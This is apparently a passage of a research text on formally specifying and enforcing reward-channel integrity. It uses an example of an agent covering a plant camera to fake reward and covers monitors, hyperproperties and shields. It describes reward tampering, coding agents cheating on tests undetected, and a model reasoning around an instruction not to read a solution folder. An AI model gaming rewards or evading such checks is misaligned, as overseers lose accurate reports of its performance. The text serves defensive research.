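Before relying on a rule about single runs, a specifier should check whether the instruments can distinguish runs that break the rule from runs that follow it. This check compares runs. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) requires that if two runs produce the same observations and one contains a fault, the other must too. The two runs with the old picture fail this test, as do the watering and covering runs if the checker cannot see actions.

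Statistics can help a little. If a wet plant has a 3% chance of drying at each step, it has about a 5% chance of staying wet for 100 steps in a row and about a 0.2% chance of staying wet for 200. A checker could raise an alarm whenever the camera shows a wet plant for 200 steps in a row. This rule applies to a single run, needs only the camera, and has a known rate of false alarms. But an agent that could play the camera a video in which a dry plant appears every so often would not trigger the alarm.

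The rule also depends on the 3%, which the specifier has to get from a source other than a camera that may be covered. *REALab* (2020), which studies tampering by agents in simulated worlds, describes a related problem with Bayesian methods that infer the true reward from feedback. These methods require the probability of each piece of feedback for a given true reward, and the designer has to choose those probabilities in advance because true rewards never appear in the data.

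### What execution monitors can enforce

Perhaps the specifier could drop the accuracy condition and have a monitor enforce independence directly. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied which policies a mechanism can enforce if it watches the steps of a running program and stops the program when it is about to break the rules. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Such a mechanism knows what has happened so far in the current run, but not what will happen next or what could have happened instead. Schneider derives three conditions on any policy it enforces:

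- The policy judges each run on its own.
- If the policy rejects an unfinished run, it rejects every continuation of that run, because the program might stop at that point.
- If the policy rejects a run at all, it does so after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. Access control meets them, but information flow fails the first, because whether information flows from *x* to *y* in one run depends partly on the values *y* takes in other possible runs. So no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly the absence of information flow, and the same reasoning applies to independence.

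A monitor can still enforce a stricter policy that implies independence, as the monitor by Birgisson and colleagues does. According to Schneider, all monitors that claim to prevent information flow work this way. The strictest such policy forbids everything. The accuracy condition is also such a policy, since it guarantees independence but also rejects a camera that misreads the plant for reasons unrelated to the agent.

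Schneider's result covers monitors that replace a forbidden step with an acceptable one, as some shields do, but not mechanisms that also use information about the program's future or its other possible runs. A shield's model of the environment provides such information, and Schneider left open how much more a mechanism could enforce with it.

Monitors also cannot enforce every safety property. One of Schneider's examples is the rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Each violation shows at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) therefore separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. They prove that a monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation results from an action it can prevent. For example, a monitor can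 enforce "no login within three time units of a failure" by blocking the login, but it cannot enforce "a delivery within three time units of every request", because the passing of time breaks this rule.

The accuracy condition has this problem too. Suppose the agent covers the lens while the plant is wet. The reward is still correct, so the run satisfies the condition. When the plant later dries out, the reward stays at 1 and the run violates the condition. A monitor cannot prevent the violation at that point because it cannot stop the plant from drying. It would have to block *cover* earlier, while the reward was still correct, and for that it needs a model in which wet plants can dry out.

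Schneider also assumes that the monitor's input is correct and complete, which rules out a monitor that reads the plant's state from the camera.

### Rules about access

A specifier without *f* or a trusted view of the plant will probably fall back on a rule about access, such as "never touch the camera". Clarkson and Schneider give the general form of such a rule as a trace property. It is the set of traces *t* in which, for every step *i*,

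rightsReq(*t*[*i*]) ⊆ acm(*t*[*i* − 1])[subj(*t*[*i*]), obj(*t*[*i*])].

Here *t*[*i*] is the state at step *i*. For the operation that led to this state, subj gives the user who requested it, obj gives the object it involved, and rightsReq gives the rights it needed. The access control matrix, acm, is a table of who may do what to which object. The formula requires every operation to have the rights it needs in the table from one step earlier, so an operation cannot grant itself permission. This requirement is a safety property because an operation without the necessary rights completes a bad prefix.

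For the plant, the table would let the agent change the soil but not the camera. The checker then needs only a complete record of what the agent did to which object, so access rules are easy to enforce with little overhead, at least in software. But "never touch the camera" is not one of Schneider's stricter policies, because an agent can obey it and still corrupt its reward. The following table compares four acts.

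| Act | Touches the camera? | Reward afterwards | Access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| water a dry plant | no | right | allows |
| clean a dusty lens | yes | right | forbids |
| tape a picture of a wet plant to the lens, with the plant dry | yes | wrong | forbids |
| stand the same picture in front of the camera, with the plant dry | no | wrong | allows |

The access rule gets two of the four acts wrong. It forbids cleaning the lens, even when dust makes a wet plant look dry and the reward is 0 when it should be 1. Cleaning the lens would correct the reward, so forbidding it preserves an error that violates the accuracy condition. The rule also permits putting a picture on a stand, because the agent never touches the camera, although this is as harmful as putting the picture on the lens.

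*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar pair of cases. In its gridworld, the agent can fool the reward function with fake observations, which the paper compares to little pictures taped to part of the camera lens. The access rule would catch those. But the paper also notes that if the agent and the reward function share observations, the agent changes the reward function's input just by turning its head.

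The specifier could try to widen the meaning of "touch". Schneider warns of the difficulty, using the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule is only as good as its definition of "send", and a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep inside it. A wider rule for the camera might forbid anything between the plant and the lens. This would rule out an ordinary watering can passing briefly through the view, but still allow the agent to spray the leaves with gloss. The checker would also need a second sensor to detect what is in front of the first.

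Tests on coding agents have produced both kinds of error. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, applied a fixed set of rules to a record of agents' actions that the agents could not edit. The rules covered actions such as changing test files, reading outside the workspace and trying to use the network. They flagged 27 of 55 runs in which an agent had cheated on an impossible task, and 5 of 202 honest passes. In all five of those passes, the agent had tried to use the network but had not cheated. None of the 55 cheating runs left an edited test file behind. The agents had written special cases into the program they were supposed to write, which a rule against changing the tests would not detect.

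Roth and colleagues use an access rule in their benchmark. They place a folder with the solution and the tests in the agent's file system and record a hack whenever the agent reads or writes the files inside. An agent that cheats without touching the folder counts as honest, so they describe their method as "sound but not complete" and their rates as lower bounds. The wording of the rule mattered even with a single folder. Under instructions not to read the folder's content, one model, GLM-5.2, noted in its reasoning that it had already run the scripts there and that the instructions did not forbid running them.

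Some recent instructions for judging coding agents base the judgment on the effect of an access instead. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) includes the guideline "Judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected." This guideline allows installing a package from the network but not downloading the answer. The instructions in *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, note that the grader overwrites certain test files, so an agent cannot change its score by editing those but can by editing others. They also tell the judge to distinguish reading a project's past versions, which is normal debugging, from reading a later version that contains the fix. The same command can show both, which the instructions describe as the most common source of false positives.

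## Writing the condition as a comparison between runs

Someone who cannot write down the intended reward can still require independence, meaning that two runs with the same plant history earn the same rewards. Stating this precisely requires a type of requirement that applies to a whole system, and a language in which one formula can refer to two runs.

### Requirements on sets of traces

Clarkson and Schneider treat a system as the set *T* of all traces it can produce. The system satisfies a trace property *P* if *T* ⊆ *P*. A hyperproperty *H* is a set of allowed systems, and so a set of sets of traces. The system satisfies *H* if *T* ∈ *H*.

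One of their examples is a promise about response times. "The mean response time in each run is less than one second" is a trace property. "The mean response time over all runs is less than one second" is a hyperproperty but not a trace property, because a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast.

Every trace property *P* has an equivalent hyperproperty, which allows exactly those systems whose traces all belong to *P*. Clarkson and Schneider call this hyperproperty the lift of *P*. The question for the reward channel is whether independence is the lift of some trace property.

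Safety also extends to hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who watches the system run and may reset it at any time to watch another run, so at any moment the observer has a finite number of unfinished traces. A hyperproperty is hypersafety if every system that violates it can produce a finite set of unfinished traces that proves the violation, no matter how those traces continue or what other traces are added. It is *k*-safety if *k* traces are always enough. Ordinary safety properties correspond to 1-safety, because a single bad prefix proves the violation.

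Some rules have a larger *k*. For example, a system might split a secret into *k* shares and require that nobody obtain all of them. If each run reveals only one share, proving a violation takes *k* runs.

### The two-trace condition

An LTL formula concerns one trace. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended LTL to HyperLTL, in which a formula can name several traces. It begins with quantifiers, "for all traces *t*₁" (∀*t*₁) or "there is a trace *t*₂" (∃*t*₂), which range over the traces of the system. An LTL formula follows, in which every proposition carries the number of the trace it refers to. So *wet*₁ means that the plant is wet on *t*₁, and

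∀*t*₁ ∀*t*₂ G(*wet*₁ ↔ *wet*₂)

requires the plant to have the same history in every run. The temporal operators move along all the named traces in step, so the formula compares the third entry of one trace with the third entry of the other.

The reward condition needs one more operator, W, or "weak until". φ W ψ holds if φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never does. The two-trace condition is then

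∀*t*₁ ∀*t*₂ (*r*₁ = *r*₂) W (*wet*₁ ≠ *wet*₂).

For any two traces, the rewards agree for as long as the plant histories agree. If the true state has more components than wetness, the right-hand side becomes "some component of the true state differs".

Take two runs that begin with a dry plant and a clear lens:

(dry, clear, 0) → idle → (dry, clear, 0) → …

(dry, clear, 0) → cover → (dry, covered, 1) → …

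At the second entry, both plants are still dry, but one reward is 0 and the other is 1. Any system that can produce both of these beginnings violates the condition, whatever happens afterwards. Every other violation also appears at a specific step in a pair of traces, so the condition is a 2-safety property.

If the agent waters the plant in the second run instead, the plants differ at the second entry, and the condition requires nothing of this pair after that. The condition therefore permits gardening without a list of permitted actions. A picture on a stand or an edited configuration file violates the condition, even if nobody anticipated it. So does a picture left in place from the day before, if the set of traces includes runs that start behind it.

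A violation doesn't show which of the two rewards is wrong. If the agent cleans a dusty lens in front of a wet plant in one run and idles in another, the rewards differ and the pair violates the condition, but the reward is correct in the run where the agent cleans the lens. A designer would welcome this cleaning, even though it counts as tampering under a definition that covers every influence outside the true state.

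### Observational determinism

The two-trace condition adapts a policy from computer security called observational determinism. That policy requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs, whatever the secrets are, so the system looks deterministic to someone who sees only those inputs and outputs. The two-trace condition treats the plant's wetness as the public input, the reward as the public output, and the lens, the grading code and the agent's actions as the secrets.

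The match isn't exact, because public inputs come from outside the system, whereas the agent partly determines how wet the plant is. A closer parallel is a password checker, which has to reveal whether a password was correct. Clarkson and colleagues compare only runs in which the passwords were both right or both wrong, so a difference in output between a right and a wrong password doesn't count as a leak. Security researchers call this kind of exception declassification. Comparing only runs with the same plant history makes the same kind of exception for watering.

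Published formulas for observational determinism differ in which inputs they compare, and not all of them suit a reward channel. The one by Clarkson and colleagues compares inputs only at the first step. Applied to the plant, it would require equal rewards forever from any two runs that start with a dry plant, which rules out earning a reward by watering. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) uses a version that compares inputs over the whole run:

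∀*t*₁ ∀*t*₂ G(*wet*₁ = *wet*₂) → G(*r*₁ = *r*₂)

This formula is too lenient. Suppose the agent covers the lens at the first step and waters the plant at the tenth in one run, and only idles in the other. The plant histories eventually differ, so the formula allows the false rewards in between. Since a later difference in the plant histories can always make an earlier difference in rewards permissible, no pair of finite beginnings can prove a violation, and the formula isn't a hypersafety property.

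The version with W comes from *Deciding Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Hahn, 2016), which describes it as slightly stronger than the version with two G's. The W version allows outputs to differ only once the inputs have differed.

### Why no rule about single runs is equivalent

The proof uses two systems, each of which can produce only one trace. The plant is always dry in both traces, but the reward is always 0 in the first and always 1 in the second. Each system satisfies the two-trace condition because its only trace can be compared only with itself.

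Now suppose some trace property *P* were equivalent to the condition. Both systems satisfy the condition, so both traces would belong to *P*. A third system that can produce either trace would then also satisfy *P*. But in this system the plant histories agree and the rewards differ at the first step, so it violates the condition. Therefore, no trace property is equivalent to the condition.

The proof holds even if the traces record the plant, the lens, the reward and every action. A checker of single runs then has complete information about each run but still cannot decide whether a reward of 1 for a dry plant is acceptable, because that depends on what else the system can do. This differs from the case of a covered camera with no other sensor, where the checker fails for lack of information.

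A trace property can still imply the condition by fixing the reward at each step as a function *g* of the plant's history up to that step. A system satisfies the two-trace condition exactly when some such function gives its rewards. If there is such a function, equal histories lead to equal rewards. Conversely, if equal histories always come with equal rewards, we can define *g* by assigning to each history the reward that occurs with it in the traces.

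For any particular *g*, "the reward always equals *g* of the plant's history" is a rule about single runs. The accuracy condition is the case in which *g* is the intended reward function *f*, applied to the current state. The two-trace condition requires the channel to obey some rule of this form but doesn't specify which one. A specifier who knows the right *g* doesn't need to compare runs.

### What the specifier still has to know

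The table applies both conditions to several versions of the plant's reward channel. Only in the last row can the agent interfere with it.

| Reward channel | Accuracy condition | Two-trace condition |
|---|---|---|
| works perfectly | holds | holds |
| reward stuck at 0 | fails | holds |
| "wet" and "dry" swapped in the grading code | fails | holds |
| every image arrives one step late | fails | holds |
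| glare sometimes makes the camera misread | fails | fails |
| agent can cover the lens | fails | fails |

A camera stuck at 0 gives a reading that doesn't depend on the agent at all, but that reading is useless for training. The two-trace condition therefore cannot replace an ordinary test of whether the camera works. That test can take place before training begins, when no agent has had a chance to interfere.

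Glare complicates both conditions because it gives different rewards to two runs with the same plant history, though the agent did not cause the difference. If a light sensor records the glare, the specifier can add "or the glare differs" to the right-hand side of the formula. Otherwise, the specifier has to compare probabilities of rewards instead of single rewards.

In exchange, the specifier no longer needs *f*. For a house-cleaning robot, the specifier can require that two runs with identical houses earn identical rewards without defining cleanliness. But two real houses are almost never exactly identical, so the condition would almost never apply. The specifier has to choose a coarser description of the house, and a description that leaves out something the reward should measure causes false alarms. For example, if the plant's true state is recorded only as "wet" or "dry", but a good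 grader also deducts points for overwatering, two runs can have the same recorded history and correctly earn different rewards.

The opposite mistake is to include too much in the description of the true state. If the description includes the lens, covering the lens counts as a difference in the true state, and the condition allows whatever rewards follow.

The specifier still needs a trusted reading of the true state. The camera's image is easy to record, but it can't replace *wet* in the condition. The grading code computes the reward from the image, so two runs with the same images have the same rewards even when each camera has a picture in front of it. A check that compared images would therefore detect only tampering with the grading code, and a channel could pass it with its lens covered from beginning to end.

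### The missing comparison

HyperLTL's quantifiers range over whatever set of traces the specifier supplies. If the specifier makes the obvious choice, the set of runs that the trained agent can produce, the condition can fail to detect even blatant tampering.

Consider an agent that covers the lens as soon as the plant is dry and otherwise idles. It never waters anything. Each run starts with a wet plant and a clear lens, and the plant may dry out at any step. One possible run is

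(wet, clear, 1) → idle → (wet, clear, 1) → idle → (dry, clear, 0) → cover → (dry, covered, 1) → idle → …

If the plant dries one step later, the run is

(wet, clear, 1) → idle → (wet, clear, 1) → idle → (wet, clear, 1) → idle → (dry, clear, 0) → cover → …

The rewards agree at the first two entries. At the third, the plants differ, so the condition requires nothing more. The same holds for any two drying times, and when one plant never dries. The agent therefore satisfies the two-trace condition, even though it leaves the plant dry forever and collects a reward of 1 at every step but one after the plant dries.

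The agent passes because its policy is deterministic and only the drying time varies. The plant's history therefore determines the agent's actions, and through them the state of the lens and the reward, so two runs with the same plant history are identical. Every other deterministic policy would pass for the same reason, however badly it behaved. If a set of traces satisfies a formula that has only "for all" quantifiers, then so does each trace alone, a related fact that Finkbeiner and Hahn use to simplify their decision procedure. A single trace always passes the two-trace condition because it is compared only with itself.

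The run that would expose the agent is the one in which it leaves the lens alone after the plant dries:

(wet, clear, 1) → idle → (wet, clear, 1) → idle → (dry, clear, 0) → idle → (dry, clear, 0) → …

In a run where the agent idles in front of a dry plant with a clear lens, the fourth entry has the same plant history as in the first run, but a reward of 0 instead of 1. This agent never produces such a run, so the comparison is missing. An agent that covered the lens at random half the time would produce both runs and fail the check. Exploration during training also produces such pairs, but they become rarer as the agent settles on covering the lens. The check is therefore easier to pass for an agent that tampers more consistently.

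The problem could come up in practice, since reinforcement learning with HyperLTL objectives already exists. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains policies to maximise the probability that their traces satisfy a given formula. The paper applies this to tasks such as coordinating a firefighter and a medic in a burning grid, not to protecting reward channels. If someone gave such a system the two-trace condition as its objective, two policies that both covered the lens at the first step would satisfy it.

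### Checking the open system

The remedy is to apply the condition to all traces of the open system, in which the agent can take any action at any step. Security researchers often start with open systems. In *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2014), every machine accepts every action in every state, and a strategy (a "policy" in reinforcement learning) selects some of the machine's runs.

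The open system for the plant violates the condition because it contains both the run in which the agent covers the lens over a dry plant and the run in which it idles. This is a fact about the channel, so it holds even if the trained agent tends the plant honestly and never goes near the camera. To learn whether restricting the agent would be enough to satisfy the condition, the specifier can remove the forbidden actions, leave everything else open, and check again.

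There are infinitely many pairs of runs to compare, but the check is easy when the model is finite. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a *k*-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies of the system running side by side. For the plant, two copies have 4 × 4 = 16 joint states. The checker starts both copies with a dry plant and a clear lens, lets each take any action, and stops following a pair once its plants differ. If *cover* is available, one step leads to a pair with two dry plants, one clear lens and one covered lens, where the rewards differ. If *cover* is not available, both lenses stay clear and the checker inspects only two joint states, one with both plants dry and one with both wet. The rewards agree in each, so the restricted system satisfies the condition.

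The requirement therefore becomes a rule about single runs of a doubled system, which has to exist in a model or a simulator. This is the simplest way to do the check, but it is not always practical. A model with a million states has a trillion joint states, and Clarkson and colleagues (2014) describe the algorithm as impractical for real programs. The number of comparisons is still much less of a problem than in formulas that mix "for all" and "there is". According to Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2023), each additional switch between the two exponentially increases the worst-case amount of computation.

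The model has to contain every run the real system can produce. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) proves that if a formula holds when a "for all" quantifier ranges over a larger set that includes the system's traces, it also holds for the system. Extra traces can at worst cause false alarms, but missing traces can hide a violation. A model whose designer forgot about the picture would therefore pass this check, just as it would get past a shield.

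Chalupa and colleagues also offer a way to judge a particular agent without restricting its actions. Their formulas distinguish observed traces, which come from the running system, from constructed traces, which a function called a generator produces. For the plant, the generator could take an observed run and construct the run that a clear, untouched camera would have recorded for the same plant history. The formula would then compare every observed run with its honest counterpart:

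∀*t*₁ observed, ∀*t*₂ ∈ *honest*(*t*₁): (*r*₁ = *r*₂) W (*wet*₁ ≠ *wet*₂)

The agent that covers the lens over a dry plant fails this condition, because the generator supplies the run that the agent never produces. The honest gardener passes. The condition requires a trusted copy of the reward channel, such as a simulated camera or a person who grades the plant directly. This is easier to obtain than a formula for *f*, since the copy only has to grade the plants it is given. But once the copy can grade every observed run, the condition amounts to an accuracy condition with the copy's grades in place of *f*.

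### Removing runs

A shield blocks some actions and so removes traces from the open system. Training then removes more as the agent settles on one policy. Engineers call this refinement when they develop a program step by step from a loose specification. System A refines system B if B can do everything A can do. Refinement cannot break a trace property, because if all of B's traces are allowed, the ones that remain in A are allowed too.

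It can break a hyperproperty. In an example by Clarkson and Schneider, a system holds a secret bit *h* and outputs 0, 1 or *h*, with nothing to determine which. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy "the possible outputs do not depend on the secret". Removing the runs in which it outputs a fixed 0 or 1 leaves a system that always outputs *h* and so reveals the secret, though it does nothing that the original system could not do.

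The two-trace condition doesn't have this weakness, because removing traces from a set can't create a bad pair. Clarkson and Schneider call such hyperproperties subset-closed and prove that all hypersafety requirements belong to this class. If the open system without *cover* satisfies the two-trace condition, then every policy that never covers the lens and every system that results from adding another shield also satisfy it.

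However, removing traces can make a system that violates the condition satisfy it without removing the tampering. Suppose a shield blocked *water* and *idle* at the first step, so that the agent had to cover the lens. If every run started with a dry plant and a clear lens, every run would earn 0 and then 1 forever, and the condition would hold. An algorithm that searches for any restriction satisfying the formula might find this shield. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) limits needless intervention by requiring a mechanism to leave the system's behaviour alone while it is still possible to satisfy the formula.

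The policy that the secret-bit system satisfied is one of a family of requirements that combine "for all" with "there is". The best known is generalized noninterference, which requires that for any two traces there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public inputs and outputs of the second. Applied to a reward channel, it would require only that the same rewards remain possible whatever the agent does to the camera. This may appeal to a specifier with an unreliable camera, because random misreadings would not violate it.

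Cassez and colleagues describe a machine that shows what can go wrong, which they credit in essence to Wittbold and Johnson. In the plant example, the machine would be a faulty camera with a status light that comes on at random and a button the agent can press. The plant is dry throughout.

| Light | Agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| off | leaves the button alone | 0 |
| off | presses the button | 1 |
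| on | leaves the button alone | 1 |
| on | presses the button | 0 |

Both rewards are possible whether or not the agent presses the button, so the open system satisfies generalized noninterference. But an agent that can see the light can earn a reward of 1 every time by pressing the button only when the light is off. This camera fails the two-trace condition because the same dry plant yields a reward of 0 in some runs and 1 in others.

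A shield can also break the weaker requirement. Suppose the shield forbids pressing the button while the light is on, perhaps to protect the hardware. That removes the last row of the table. Pressing the button now always earns 1, but not pressing it can earn either reward, so the possible rewards depend on what the agent does to the camera. A specifier who verified generalized noninterference before adding the shield would have to verify it again afterwards.

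Wittbold and Johnson responded with a stronger requirement, nondeducibility on strategies. For a reward channel, the set of possible reward sequences would have to be the same for every strategy the agent might follow. The faulty camera fails this test because the agent that watches the light can never receive a 0. But the requirement is much harder to verify. Cassez and colleagues show that checking it can take exponential memory in the size of the system, whereas polynomial memory is enough for the weaker version.

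The two kinds of formula also differ in what a tester can learn by watching runs. One bad pair proves that the system violates the two-trace condition, but no number of good pairs can prove that it satisfies the condition, because a later run may form a bad pair with an earlier one. With generalized noninterference, a tester who hasn't seen the required third run cannot even report a violation, since that run may still appear. Chalupa and colleagues note that, without further knowledge of the system, monitoring generally cannot confirm or refute requirements of this mixed kind.

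## Enforcing the condition with a shield

Checking the open system can show a specifier that the agent could corrupt its reward, but it doesn't stop the agent. Ordinary shields cannot enforce the two-trace condition, though there are several workarounds.

### The formula in an ordinary shield

A shield checks each proposed action against only the run in progress. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must never turn left twice in a row. When the robot proposes a second left turn, the shield substitutes another move, such as a right turn. The two-trace condition also involves a second run, which the shield does not have.

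No trace property is equivalent to the condition, so rewording it for one trace doesn't help. In *Synthesizing Reactive Systems from Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018) give a quick test for other formulas of this kind whose quantifiers are all "for all". The test collapses the formula by using the same trace for every quantifier. The original is equivalent to a formula about single traces only if it is equivalent to this collapsed one.

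Collapsing the two-trace condition gives

∀*t* (*r* = *r*) W (*wet* ≠ *wet*),

which is true of every trace, because a reward always equals itself. A designer who gave the collapsed version to a shield would get a shield that never blocks anything.

### Correcting the rewards

Coenen and colleagues enforce hyperproperties directly. Their mechanism monitors the inputs and outputs of a running system. If an output would mean that the traces so far could no longer satisfy the formula, the mechanism replaces it. The mechanism has no model of the system and treats it as a black box.

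In the plant example, the natural input is the wetness and the natural output is the reward, so the shield would sit at the end of the reward channel and overwrite rewards before they reach the agent. In this framework, each step's output comes before its input, so the reward would arrive one step late. Placing the shield at the agent, with actions as outputs, doesn't work without further assumptions. Rewards would then be inputs, and nothing in the formula would prevent two dry plants from earning different rewards at the first step, whatever the agents do. The algorithm would therefore stop with an error before the run began. To avoid this, the specifier would have to add a model of the plant and the camera to the formula.

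Coenen and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the parallel model, a fixed number *n* of traces grow side by side, as when a designer trains an agent in *n* simulated rooms at once. The algorithm writes out the formula for every way of choosing traces from the *n* available and joins the results with "and". With three plants, after dropping repetitions, the two-trace condition becomes

((*r*₁ = *r*₂) W (*wet*₁ ≠ *wet*₂)) ∧ ((*r*₁ = *r*₃) W (*wet*₁ ≠ *wet*₃)) ∧ ((*r*₂ = *r*₃) W (*wet*₂ ≠ *wet*₃)).

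This is an ordinary LTL formula about a single system that happens to contain three plants.

The algorithm then turns the formula into a parity game, in which the mechanism and the environment take turns moving along a graph. Each state has a number, and the mechanism wins an infinite play if the highest number that appears infinitely often is even. Parity games can represent requirements with "eventually", which the simpler games behind most shields cannot. As with a shield, the algorithm computes the winning region in advance. During the run, the mechanism leaves the outputs alone until one would leave the region, then takes over and supplies that output and all later ones.

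Nearly all the computation happens before the run starts. Coenen and colleagues say its running time is triple exponential in the number of traces, with one exponential from the size of the LTL formula and two from turning the formula into a game. This looks too pessimistic for a formula with two quantifiers, since there are only *n*² ways to choose two traces from *n*, but the two exponentials from the game are still enough to make the computation difficult.

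They tested the method on Lamport's bakery protocol, which makes processes take turns at a shared resource. The protocol should treat two processes alike, so that swapping their roles in a run also swaps who gets access. Earlier work had shown that the implementation they used violates this symmetry. Building and solving the game for pairs of traces took 313 seconds. For more than two traces, the construction had not finished after two hours. After the game for pairs was solved, processing a pair of 10,000-step traces took about 0.15 seconds, even though the mechanism had to intervene in all ten pairs.

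A second experiment enforced observational determinism on random traces. Its smallest version had one input bit and one output bit, like the plant. Preparation took about half a second for three traces and 66 seconds for eight.

The method is therefore feasible for a handful of plants, but it may not produce the right rewards. Suppose two plants are both dry and one agent covers its lens. The rewards would be 0 and 1, so the mechanism has to intervene. It can satisfy the formula equally well by giving both agents 0, which is correct, or by giving both agents 1.

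In the sequential model, as in episodic training, traces arrive one after another with no limit on their number, and the mechanism cannot change a trace once it is complete. Coenen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every formula with only "for all" quantifiers, whether a mechanism can enforce it in this setting. An algorithm can still guarantee enforcement for the rest of the current trace by building a new game for each trace, though the computation required grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. For formulas that describe safety properties, the algorithm can reuse the winning region from earlier traces.

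The two-trace condition is simple enough for a lookup table to enforce, so this result doesn't matter here. When a plant history occurs for the first time, the mechanism passes the reward on and records it. Whenever the same history occurs again, the mechanism gives the recorded reward, even if that reward was corrupted. If the agent covers the lens over a dry plant on the first day and receives 1, then an agent that idles in front of a dry plant with a clear lens on the second day also receives 1 instead of the correct reward. The designer could fill the table beforehand from runs with an untouched camera, but a table with the correct reward for each plant history is just the intended reward function in another form.

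### Searching for actions to block

An ordinary shield leaves the rewards alone and blocks actions. Can an algorithm work out from the two-trace condition which actions to block?

The general problem, called synthesis, is to construct a system that satisfies a given formula whatever inputs arrive. Finkbeiner and Hahn's group show that for HyperLTL this is decidable when all the quantifiers are "there is", and also when a single "for all" follows them. With two "for all" quantifiers it is undecidable in general, because two are enough to require that one output depend only on input *a* and another only on input *b*. Meeting that requirement amounts to designing two components that each receive only one of the two inputs, a problem that Pnueli and Rosner proved undecidable in 1990.

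Finkbeiner and colleagues also identify an easier case, in which the designer can order the outputs so that each may depend on everything the previous one may. The two-trace condition fits this pattern, since the reward may depend only on the plant, while the agent's actions may depend on the plant and everything else. But a system built this way would generate its own rewards, so the approach doesn't help protect an existing camera.

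A shield designer normally has a model of the environment, which makes the problem easier. In *Controller Synthesis for Hyperproperties*, Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2021) start from a finite model, which control engineers call a "plant", whose transitions are either controllable or uncontrollable. The task is to delete controllable transitions until the remaining system satisfies a HyperLTL formula. They prove that this problem is always decidable. For formulas with only "for all" quantifiers, and at least two of them, it is NP-complete in the size of the model. No known algorithm finds a suitable set of deletions quickly in every case, although a proposed set can be checked quickly.

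With an ordinary safety rule, a designer can merge two correct shields by allowing every action that either of them allows. The result is still correct, so there is a single most permissive shield. One difficulty with the two-trace condition is that merging two correct shields can violate it. In the plant example, if every run starts with a dry plant and a clear lens, the designer can satisfy the condition by forbidding *cover* altogether or by forcing the agent to cover the lens at the first step. The merged shield would violate the condition, so an algorithm has to pick one of the two.

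Adding single-run rules narrows the choice. *Smart Contract Synthesis Modulo Hyperproperties* (2022) combines single-run rules with requirements that compare runs, for programs that run on a blockchain. The method first computes the winning region for the single-run rules, which is the most general solution, and then prunes it until it satisfies a requirement that compares runs. It produced a voting contract that met several such requirements.

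In the plant example, pruning could still leave the camera useless. Suppose the designer adds the rule that the plant is never dry for two steps in a row. The agent can then no longer start by covering the lens while the plant is dry. But a shield could make it water first, cover the lens at the second step, and water again whenever the plant dries out. Every run would earn 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, and both requirements would hold.

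Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner also report an unintended solution, in an example where two parties exchange a message and a trusted third party issues receipts so that neither can later deny taking part. One controller that satisfies the formula issues the receipts after the sender has sent the message directly to the recipient, although the third party never received it. The controller can do this because it acts on the full state of the model, including events the third party cannot observe. Ruling it out requires another condition that compares runs, under which the third party must act the same way in any two runs where it has received the same messages. A shield that has no reading of the plant's wetness would need a similar restriction.

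### Two copies of a known model

A simpler method compares runs only once, while the designer is building the shield. It uses self-composition, which means running two copies of a system side by side. According to *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009), the idea first appeared in 2003, and Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk explored it in depth and named it a year later.

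*ct-fuzz* (2019), a paper on finding secrets that leak through a program's running time, turns leaks into crashes by combining two copies of the program into one. The combined program crashes when the two copies should look alike to an observer but don't.

In eight of the plant's 16 joint states, both plants are wet or both are dry, and in two of these eight the rewards differ:

- (dry, clear) with reward 0, and (dry, covered) with reward 1
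- the same two states in the opposite order

To remove the conflict, the designer has to mark one of these two states as bad, but the comparison doesn't determine which. Suppose the designer marks "dry, clear", and every run starts with a wet plant and a clear lens. The plant may dry out at any step, so the agent can only avoid the bad state by covering the lens immediately. The shield would force it to tamper, and the resulting system would still satisfy the two-trace condition, since every reward would be 1. The designer has to know that the clear lens is the trustworthy one and mark "dry, covered" instead.

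The rule is now

G ¬(¬*wet* ∧ *covered*),

and the game for it needs only one copy of the plant. The algorithm starts with the three states that aren't bad. It then removes "wet, covered", because the plant may dry out there whatever the agent does, and the next state would be the bad one. It keeps the two states with a clear lens, since watering and idling both leave the lens clear. Another round removes nothing.

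| State | Status | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| dry, clear | in the winning region | water, idle |
| wet, clear | in the winning region | water, idle |
| wet, covered | removed in the first round | – |
| dry, covered | bad | – |

Covering the lens in either remaining state leads out of the winning region, so the shield always forbids it. If the plant never dried out, "wet, covered" would remain in the region, and the shield would let the agent cover the lens while the plant was wet, because the reward would stay correct.

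The shield enforces a plain LTL rule that concerns one run at a time. The label "bad" accounts for the comparison between runs, because the designer assigned it by comparing pairs of states. In every run the shield permits, a dry plant earns 0 and a wet plant earns 1, so the shielded system satisfies both the two-trace condition and the accuracy condition.

### What this shield needs

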